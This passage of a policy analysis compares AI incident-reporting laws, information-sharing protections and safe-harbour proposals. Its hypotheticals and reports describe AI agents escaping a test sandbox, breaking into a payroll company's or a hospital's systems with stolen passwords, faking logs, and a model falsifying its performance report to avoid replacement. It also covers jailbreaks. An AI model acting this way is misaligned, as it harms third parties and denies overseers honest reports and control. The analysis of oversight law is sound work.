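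The European Union imposes a broader duty, but the law itself gives fewer details. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses this risk. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

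A code of practice published in July 2025 sets the deadlines. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a theft of weights. They have ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

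| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
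| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; other agencies may receive reports | Same as California | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Attorney General, through a civil suit | Attorney General, through a civil suit | European Commission |

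A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the European Union up to $600 million in penalties, but it would owe California no more than $1 million for one unreported incident. In both states the penalty applies only to large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a sufficiently large model has the same duty to report, but the state can't fine it under these laws for failing to do so.

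### Who reads the reports and what comes back

California's law shows that a government can require reports without having the same office receive them and seek penalties. Because the Office of Emergency Services can't seek penalties, a developer may find it easier to speak frankly to that office than to a prosecutor.

California's separation of reporting from enforcement is incomplete, because the emergency office may forward a report to "appropriate state agencies", and SB 53 contains no rule against using it as evidence. The two functions are less separate in New York. The office that receives reports must consider sending them to the Attorney General, according to a summary of the act by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the Department of Financial Services,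 which houses that office, has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. The European Union leaves both reporting and enforcement to its AI Office.

None of these laws entitles the developer to anything in return. California's emergency office must review each report, but it has no duty to reply or to warn other developers. From 2027 it must send the Governor and the Legislature an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports. The summary won't identify the models involved, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. New York's office must produce a similar report from 2028, and may add recommendations and anything else it considers relevant to safety. Developers could learn from either report, but perhaps not until a year after the event.

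The emergency office has the means to do more. It receives the reports through the state's cybersecurity centre, which also offers public bodies free membership of an information sharing and analysis centre for state and local government, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The cybersecurity centre could remove a developer's name from a report and send the useful part to other developers. The page explains how to submit a report but doesn't mention such a service. The European AI Office could do the same for signatories of the code. Article 78(5) of the AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, and Arnold and Llerena would like the United States to make such an agreement.

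There seems to be no public case yet of any of these offices turning an incident report into a warning or a lesson for developers. New York's office could not have done so, because the state's law is not yet in force. In California, it is not clear that any reports have been filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the state has received no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have not reported it.

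### One break-in under all three laws

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. It has switched off the model's safeguards and isolated the test from the internet. On Monday, 1 March 2027, its staff discover that an agent escaped over the weekend, entered a payroll company's system with a stolen password and copied files to help it with the test. The payroll company spends $200,000 on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

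In California the developer probably has nothing to report. The agent injured no one and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The deception category is harder to rule out. The agent used a stolen password against the payroll company, but the law covers only deception of the developer. If the agent also faked its activity logs, it may have deceived the developer too. The developer could reply that this happened during a test. KQED understood SB 53 to exclude tests of this kind, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that the exclusion applies when an agent being tested for hacking also escapes. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the break-in must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which they consider the hardest condition to meet.

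California officials have faced a similar question. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Large developers must also send the office a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the developer might mention the payroll break-in there anyway. But that summary covers the company's own assessments, and the company decides what to assess.

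New York uses the same definition, so a case like this probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident there either, and then the state's shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help. The new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to clarify the definition before such a case arises.

A developer that has signed the European code might have to report by Saturday, 6 March, because its model carried out a cyberattack. It could argue that a $200,000 break-in was not serious enough to report. It could also point out that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The second argument would be weaker if the agent also used a model already on sale, as OpenAI's agents did.

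Suppose the agent instead enters a hospital's system and shuts down its equipment, and a patient is injured. If officials agree that this was a loss of control, a term SB 53 leaves undefined, both states require a report. New York's is due by 4 March and California's by 16 March. If the equipment is still down and patients are in danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A signatory to the European code has five days to report a serious breach, or two if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible.

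The duty to report is much clearer when a patient is injured, but the developer could have learned almost as much from the payroll case, because the agent got out of the same test environment in both cases. Other developers would need to know how it got out.

### Proposals for a federal duty

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would cover the payroll case. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that tries to escape human oversight, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access to a system. It exempts behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to provoke it, but the exemption would probably not cover a hacking test in which the model gets into a third party's computer. Developers would also have to report attempted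 thefts of weights that had a credible chance of success, and some dangerous abilities they discover in their models.

The bill also covers near-misses, which are incidents that would have posed a serious risk and that only luck or an outsider prevented. If the payroll company had blocked the stolen password before the agent could use it, the developer might still have to report the attempt. The duty would apply only to models and companies that the Secretary designates in regulations.

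Moran combines this duty with a restriction on how the government may use the reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. A prosecutor could still bring a case with evidence from other sources. The Commerce Department could fine a developer up to $2 million a day for failing to report and demand records to check compliance.

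An important exception to the restriction would let officials use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The government might have described its June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models in those terms, while a developer would surely have called it regulation. A company that remembered the ban might not feel very safe under the bill, particularly since its reports would go to the department that imposed the ban.

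OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls for federal reporting of critical safety incidents and compulsory CAISI tests of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under the plan, Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. Incident reports would be required only for deployed models. Seven weeks after publishing the plan, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and one of the models involved had not been released.

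Fortune (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connects the request to the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed even though SB 53 did not require it to. The request is some evidence that companies do not always resist compulsory reporting. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence that companies would volunteer everything, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI explained it.

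*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, finds that much of the plan depends on terms and tests that don't exist yet. Khan notes that the plan never defines a critical safety incident, and compares it to CISA's compulsory cyber-incident rule, which still lacked a settled definition four years after Congress ordered it. She also worries that if Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal system was ready, developers would for a time have no working duty to report.

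Others want the government to do more than receive reports. Khan describes a proposal from Anthropic under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Compulsory testing would require far more staff and computing power than reading reports.

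### Thin reports, duplicate duties and lost time

Opponents argue that a company compelled to report will submit as little as its lawyers allow. California's form makes this easy because it requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. A developer could comply fully without saying how the test environment was built, what instructions the agent had, whether there had been earlier warning signs or how long the staff took to notice, all of which an engineer at another company would want to know.

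Arnold and Llerena accept the criticism but would strengthen the reporting duty in response. They want officials to be able to investigate and request more information after a serious event, and agencies to be able to adjust the required details as they learn. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets. SB 53 already provides two modest checks on reports that lack detail. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a serious danger.

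A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments and have companies report on unreleased models at regular intervals, instead of only when something goes wrong.

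Duplicate reporting duties are a more immediate problem. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe could have to report one injury to three offices, on three schedules and under two definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's law. A federal law would add another report unless it replaced the others.

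Both states let their offices accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the state's own rule, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of the federal report. Even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose to comply this way, because failing to follow it would then violate state law. The October guidance on incidents might qualify if it included firm deadlines.

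The third objection is that compulsory reporting could slow the response. In the first hours after an escape, the few engineers who understand what happened are also trying to stop it, and the repair may take longer if they have to help prepare a legal document. The company's lawyers may also forbid informal calls to CAISI until they have agreed on the wording of the formal report, so that a warning that would have taken ten minutes takes three days.

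The usual reply is to require very little at first. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is dealing with the incident and a fuller account afterwards. Moran's bill lets developers report before they have all the facts and add the rest later. This would probably reduce the delay, but compulsory reports still wouldn't be a good warning system. Even New York's 72-hour deadline is long if another company is running the same flawed software and could fix it in an afternoon.

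That is a reason to keep voluntary channels as well. A developer could call CAISI or other companies immediately with the technical details and send the legal notice within the deadline. The October guidance already provides for both kinds of report. The sponsors of the state laws also seem to see the two approaches as compatible. In September 2026 Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote the California and New York bills, joined an Illinois legislator in calling on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

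The two channels could still interfere with each other. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack even though SB 53 had not required anyone to report it. A developer in that position will probably have its lawyers review what it tells CAISI, because an investigator might later ask for a copy.

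## What the law protects when a developer shares information

A developer that tells CISA about a break-in risks having that information used against it. A regulator might treat the report as a confession, a customer's lawyers might demand a copy for a lawsuit, and a journalist might get one through a public-records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection against all three risks, but only for certain kinds of information.

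### What the Act covers

The Act lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This phrase overrides privacy statutes and other laws that might forbid the sharing. Companies may also share "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking traffic from certain addresses, on the same terms.

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as an attacker's scouting of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the means an attacker uses to control a machine remotely, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it. The original Act now contains only a cross-reference to this list, because the main definitions are in section 650 of Title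 6 of the US Code, as PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* notes.

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Congress excluded actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The definition concerns only computers and data, which causes most of the difficulty for AI developers.

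The company must also share for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its information from such a threat or from a vulnerability. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information that it knows is about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. In a fraudulent email, the sender's address is directly related to the threat, but the name of the employee who received it usually isn't. The Act also required DHS and DOJ to explain the rules to companies, which they did in *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators*.

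### What a company gets for following the rules

If a company follows these rules, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself. For example, a user who attacks a developer can't sue it for giving CISA the internet address he used. The Act gives similar protection to companies that monitor their own networks for attacks. CNA notes that this monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping or surveillance rules.

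The Act blocks only claims that the developer should not have shared the information. If thieves got in because the developer had left a server unpatched, customers whose data they took can still sue the developer for failing to patch it.

Protection from lawsuits also depends on where a company sends the information. When sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, which accepts submissions by email, web form or automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and for a regulated company's dealings with its own regulator. The October guidance asks developers to send voluntary reports of control incidents to CAISI and the NSA, neither of which is part of Homeland Security. A developer that sends an indicator straight to CAISI may therefore lose its protection from lawsuits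 while keeping the Act's other protections.

The other protections limit what the government may do with an indicator it receives. The 2015 Act requires officials to withhold the indicator from people who make public-records requests, under both the federal Freedom of Information Act and state equivalents, and leaves them no discretion to release it. Federal law already lets agencies withhold confidential business information, but under that exemption an official has to decide in each case whether a document qualifies, and the requester can challenge the decision in court.

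Sharing an indicator doesn't waive attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection, but sharing a document that isn't privileged doesn't make it so. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that it commissioned the report mainly for litigation. A developer's plain record of what an agent did would be even harder to keep from a court.

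CISA 2015 allows federal agencies to use a shared indicator for cybersecurity purposes, to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Congress was mainly thinking of attackers, but nothing in this list exempts the company that sent the information. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes agencies as limited to cybersecurity purposes and omits the other uses.

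No federal, state or local government may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through an enforcement action. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may, however, use the indicators to inform new rules. If twenty companies report that thieves got in through the same kind of unprotected account, officials can't use those reports to fine them for lawful conduct. But an agency with that authority can write a rule requiring companies to protect such accounts, and later fine any of the twenty that break it.

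The word "lawful" may leave a gap in the restriction. If an unprotected account already violated a security rule, a regulator could argue that the company's conduct was unlawful and that the restriction doesn't apply. Whether such restrictions work in practice depends on much more than the text.

### Three reports from an AI developer

The easiest report to protect is a list of internet addresses used in an attempt to steal a model's weights. The weights are information stored on a computer system, the attacker tried to get them without permission, and the addresses help identify the attacker. A developer that shares the list so that others can block the addresses has a cybersecurity purpose. If the attacker used an innocent employee's account, the developer should probably remove the employee's name, but it can describe how the attacker took over the account.

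It is less clear whether the law protects sharing information about distillation, even though distillation may harm the developer just as much. The copier asks the model questions through ordinary accounts and never breaks into the developer's servers. If the copier used stolen payment cards or evaded a ban, the developer could more easily show that the access was unauthorised. If the copier only broke the terms accepted at sign-up, the exclusion for consumer terms of service may apply. The developer could reply that the copier signed a business contract, but it would still have to explain how the questions harmed the system's security or the confidentiality of anything on it.

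The Act expressly covers "a method of defeating a security control", but this may not include every jailbreak, or method of defeating a model's safeguards. A security control is something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The attack CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent would easily qualify, because it could have let an outsider take over a user's computer session. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin may not qualify, because the filter it defeats protects people from poisoning and has no effect on the computer's security.

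A developer could argue that a jailbreak damages the model's integrity by making it work in a way its owner forbade. The argument is stronger if the jailbreak produced malicious code, because the model's filter then helps protect other people's computers. It is weak if the jailbreak produced information about toxins. A careful lawyer would call the legal protection doubtful in that case, and might advise the company not to share the wording that worked, which other developers need most.

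Deceptive behaviour in an internal test is the hardest case to fit into the Act. For example, a model might learn that it will be replaced if it does badly on an accounting task, and then falsify its report of its own performance. Nobody has attacked the developer, and the model has used only the files it was supposed to use. The discovery could be very important to other developers, but it probably isn't a cyber threat indicator.

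The definition of a threat doesn't require a human actor, so there is some room to argue that an AI agent's action counts. A falsified log is damaged information, and an agent that alters logs without permission looks somewhat like an intruder. However, the developer chose to run the model on its own machines, and it is far from obvious that a company's own software can make an "unauthorized effort" against it. No court seems to have decided this question.

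In the imagined break-in at the payroll company, the agent used a stolen password on someone else's computer. The Act would probably cover the password theft, the method of entry and the flaw in the test environment. It is much less likely to cover the agent's training, its written reasoning or earlier tests in which it behaved oddly, since none of these is strictly necessary to describe the intrusion. The October guidance calls for developers to explain what an agent did without permission and why. The explanation of why is more valuable for safety than the account of what the agent did, but it has less protection.

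A company can't protect a whole report by calling it an indicator. Its lawyer would probably split the report, sending the technical traces to CISA under the Act and the rest to CAISI under whatever confidentiality terms the company and CAISI have agreed. Mondaq gives similar advice for Gold Eagle, where contract terms might cover activities that the Act doesn't. Such terms can bind the agency that signs them, but they don't stop an injured third party from suing or a state attorney general from demanding records.

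### A law renewed for weeks at a time

The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed until 12 November, when the law that ended the government shutdown extended it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. That extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that it changed only the date.

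The current extension came on 2 September 2026 in Public Law 119-103, a stopgap spending measure. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December.

Retroactive protection helps a company that shared information during a gap, but its lawyers can't count on it when they give advice at the time. In October 2025 nobody could promise that Congress would renew the Act or cover the weeks of the lapse. Even so, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the lapse had only a limited effect on real-world sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, or had contracts that let them continue. Six weeks is too short to show what they would do if they thought the protection had ended permanently.

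The Act's expiry clause keeps the protections in place for information that a company shared while the Act was in force. A developer that sends an indicator on 10 December therefore stays protected whether or not Congress renews the Act, but one that waits until 12 December may have no protection.

On 3 December 2026 the Act was still in force, with no agreed successor. Every extension so far had been part of a spending law, and Congress needed to pass another spending law by 11 December to keep the government open. The White House had sent lawmakers a list of adjustments for a measure that could run to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Some Democrats were threatening to withhold their votes unless the measure restricted money for the war in Iran, so the legal protection for cyber threat reports depended partly on an unrelated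 dispute.

As a longer-term solution, Section 1706 of the House's annual defence policy bill would extend the Act through 2035, and a coalition of 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The section would require the government to be able to share indicators in real time and to offer companies technical help in using them. It would also add a legal definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. That would help a bank that uses a model to look for intruders, but it doesn't appear to protect a developer that reports that its own model behaved deceptively.

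The Senate had not begun debating its version, because a vote to start failed by 50 to 46 in July. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) lists the defence bill as still unfinished on 3 December.

Renewal has wide support in both parties. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the renewal to address his concerns about free speech (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Starks (2026) described the standoff as more than a year old in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so Paul will lose the chairmanship. The Act's prospects may improve then, but it could expire first.

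The administration has discussed the problem but has not yet offered a replacement. Task force members discussed legal comfort for infrastructure operators at their November meeting, but only reporting and sharing standards for AI developers, according to the Reuters story carried by CNA. EconoTimes adds that Reuters described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or new protection. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, and another on law enforcement.

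If the Act expires, some protection will remain. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents has its own rules, which have no expiry date. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile exempts reports to CISA, including voluntary ones, from public-records requests and prohibits governments from using the information in regulatory actions, with some qualifications. The law also prevents a report itself from being used as evidence in court, though the facts behind it can be. A 2002 statute protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. A developer could use these laws for a serious break-in reported to CISA, but they would do little to protect a warning sent to another developer or test results sent to CAISI.

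### Meetings between officials and several companies

A separate legal problem arises if officials invite a developer to regular meetings with its competitors. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that gives an agency collective advice must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available. Few companies would describe a weakness in their defences at such a meeting. The Act usually does not apply when one company talks to one agency, or when everyone at a meeting speaks only for themselves, but it could easily apply to a standing group that agrees on recommendations.

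For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council solved this problem for power companies, banks and other infrastructure operators. The Department of Homeland Security set up the council in 2006 under the Secretary's power to exempt the department's advisory committees from the 1972 law. The exemption let operators and officials plan together in private. The department ended the council in March 2025, leaving companies unsure which joint discussions they could still hold safely.

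ANCHOR-CI replaces the council. A developer's lawyer would mainly need to know who has a seat on it and which discussions the exemption covers. AI developers have no infrastructure sector of their own, so they would most naturally take part through the information technology sector, where their discussions might be limited to attacks on infrastructure.

An exemption from open-meeting rules keeps the public out of a meeting, but it doesn't stop a regulator who attends from remembering what a company said, or protect the company from being sued over it. The Secretary's power to grant this exemption doesn't cover groups that the Commerce Department runs, such as one that CAISI might form with several developers. If the Director of National Intelligence ran the group, as Rosen and Covino's plan might allow, he could exempt it on national security grounds. The choice of lead agency would therefore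 affect what members could safely say.

### Competitors, weapons and users

Antitrust law can make developers wary of talking to each other even when no official is present. Hersman notes that concerns arise when leading companies appear to pool information for their own benefit. A customer might suspect that competitors who meet every month about safety are also discussing prices.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint policy statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and narrow. A competitor cannot learn a company's prices, costs or plans from an attacker's address or a piece of malicious code. The agencies said they would consider an exchange's purpose and likely effect rather than condemn it automatically.

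Congress went further in 2015 and exempted private companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators, defensive measures or help against a threat. The exemption still doesn't permit them to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists and plans for future competition.

Some AI safety information is much closer to those forbidden subjects than an internet address is. A developer that warns competitors that its unreleased model is unexpectedly good at biology also tells them what it will soon be selling. If five developers share the names of users they have banned and all refuse to serve them, a small firm wrongly accused of distillation might call this a boycott. If the five agree to delay a feature until they have fixed a weakness, someone may call it a conspiracy to limit supply. Even if the delay is sensible, the agreement is much harder to defend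 than the exchange of information that preceded it.

Hersman treats the 2014 statement as a precedent for her fusion centre. She suggests that instead of sending data to each other, companies send anonymised data to the centre, which would combine it. This would probably work for counting attacks, but it would work less well for a warning about one unusual model whose owner may be easy to guess.

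Export controls raise a different difficulty, because they may forbid sharing the information itself. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A developer that finds its model giving unusually good advice on producing a toxin might send that advice to a competitor's safety team. If the team includes a foreign researcher, the message could be an unlicensed export. Sending it to UK AISI could be one too.

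Published information is generally free of these rules, and much of the biological information a model can provide comes from published papers. But a model may combine published facts in a way nobody has published. The developer may then have to ask a weapons specialist whether the result is controlled, even though it can't safely describe the result before getting an answer. The 2015 Act is unlikely to help, because dangerous advice is usually not a cyber threat indicator, and the final category in that term's definition excludes anything that another law forbids disclosing. Hersman thinks many of these controls are poorly suited to today's AI industry.

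Privacy law affects what a developer can say about its users. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that offer communication services to the public can hand over the contents of messages or give customers' records to the government. Congress wrote the act for telephone and early computer services, and how far it covers chatbots is unsettled. Its exceptions include emergencies that threaten death or serious injury and disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property.

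When the foreign group that worked office hours asked the model to rewrite malicious code, the developer could share the code and the addresses as indicators, and the 2015 Act would override the older privacy law. When the group began asking how to keep a toxin stable, the developer would have to rely on the emergency exception, and a few odd questions may not amount to an emergency. The developer could therefore have less legal freedom to report the more alarming conversations.

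Sharing information is legally harder when it concerns foreign users. European data protection law can treat an internet address as personal data, and an American statute can't override that law. European law recognises network security as a legitimate reason for handling such data, but a European user could still challenge a developer that passed their conversations to an American intelligence agency.

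### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

Hersman wants Congress or the administration to fill these gaps with a safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise a company that acts in good faith within set conditions. She cites the 2015 Act as the model. The centre she proposes would offer companies liability relief and a safe harbour from export controls, as well as barriers against using what they share to punish them. She also wants nondisclosure agreements and antitrust arrangements in place before the centre opens. These protections would cover the model findings and high-risk conversations that fall outside the definition of a cyber threat indicator.

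Representative Moran's bill would protect compulsory reports instead of voluntary ones, by keeping them out of evidence against the company that filed them. A third approach, in the ROOT CAUSE Act, would protect the findings of an investigation. Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced the bill with a Democratic co-sponsor in November 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to look for the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory power, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But it would investigate only major incidents, and only after a majority vote, so most of what a developer learns from its own tests would never reach it.

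One objection to a safe harbour is that it could shield negligence. Suppose a developer ignores repeated warnings that its test environment is open to the internet, and an agent gets out and shuts down a hospital's equipment. The developer sends a full report that night. If the report protected it from all claims over the incident, an injured patient could not recover damages from it, and other developers would have less reason to secure their test environments. Lawsuits may matter more for AI than for older industries because regulators have so few AI safety rules to enforce.

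Supporters can answer that protecting a report is different from protecting the conduct it describes. The 2015 Act bars claims over sharing but not claims over the break-in. Under an AI version that did the same, the patient's lawyers could still use the hospital's records, question the engineers and demand the agent's original logs. They would lose only the document the developer wrote for the government. Without any protection, the developer might never have written that document, and that would not have helped the patient or the next hospital.

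This seems the better argument, but it works only if the original evidence survives and outsiders can find it. A hospital whose equipment failed may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or which developer to ask. If the only clear account of the incident is in a confidential file, the patient's right to sue over the facts may be of little use. A safe harbour could address this by protecting developers only if they preserve their logs and tell anyone their model has harmed. It could also exclude reckless conduct and reports that deliberately omit something important.

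Each condition would give a cautious lawyer another reason to hesitate, because someone might later claim that the company hadn't met it. The 2015 Act avoids much of this by protecting a defined kind of information and setting few conditions on how the company behaved before it shared. "AI safety information" has no comparable definition. If Congress defined it broadly, a developer could label almost any embarrassing record as safety information, but a list might not cover what the next model does. Hersman's proposal depends heavily on "good faith", which she doesn't define.

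## How well voluntary sharing has worked in practice

For almost ten years before it first lapsed, the 2015 Act protected companies that shared cyber threat indicators. That is long enough to see whether companies used the protection and whether the government sent them anything useful in return.

The best-documented example is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2016 and CISA now runs. A participant's security software might send the address of a server spreading malicious code. The service checks the entry for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA then removes the sender's name and forwards the entry to the other participants' computers. Most of this happens without anyone writing or reading a report.

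### Ten years of automated sharing

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly counts of the organisations connected to the service and of the indicators and defensive measures they shared. The 2024 figures seem to be the newest published.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures |
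|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Participation grew until 2020, then halved in a year. The inspector general mainly blames poor recruitment. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes an earlier review, which found that CISA had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation found out about the service only through its own research. But the pause in promotion can't explain the largest fall in participation, which came the year before.

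The number of indicators depends on even fewer organisations. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data out of its system. As a result, the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 83 per cent of the federal collection and 89 per cent of the public one. Everyone else contributed about 1.5 million in total, which was still an improvement on 2023, but a much smaller one than the table suggests. The totals also combine several collections, so an indicator in two of them appears to be counted twice.

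Some companies report, but not many. The service had 87 participants from outside the federal government in 2024. That figure understates how many organisations receive the data, because others get it through an ISAC or a commercial security product. It probably understates the number of contributors by less, since the inspector general found that CISA relies on a small number of partners to share information.

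The Act's protections were essentially the same in 2020 and 2024, so they can't explain why participation rose to 304 and then fell to 105. Participation might have been even lower without them. But the record is a reason to expect less from an AI safe harbour, because companies that have nothing to fear from sharing may still decide it isn't worth the trouble.

CISA offers a more favourable explanation for the service's troubles. When the service began, many organisations had no good source of threat intelligence, and speed was the priority. CISA says that commercial products now meet most organisations' needs, and that security staff who already have too much information want context and precision more than volume. If CISA is right, some participants may have left because they found something better.

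### What participants got back

An internet address is a poor warning without an explanation. Criminals often rent a server for a few days and then abandon it, and the next person to rent it may be running an online shop. A hospital that receives only the address, three weeks late, would then block the shop instead of the criminals. To use the warning properly, its staff need to know what the server was doing, when, and how sure the sender was.

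Participants have complained for years that shared cyber threat indicators lack context. The DHS Office of Inspector General found limited progress on information quality in its review of 2017 and 2018. For its next review, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the office interviewed eight participants, who generally said the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators lacked enough context to act on, and some were false alarms about harmless addresses. CISA improved its list of addresses known to be safe and later added a score showing whether it could corroborate an indicator.

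The complaints continued after the upgrade. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) collects reviews from seven federal bodies for 2023 and 2024. The Treasury's security operations centre said that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Commerce Department said that many indicators lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant. Parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for other agencies to provide enough detail to act on.

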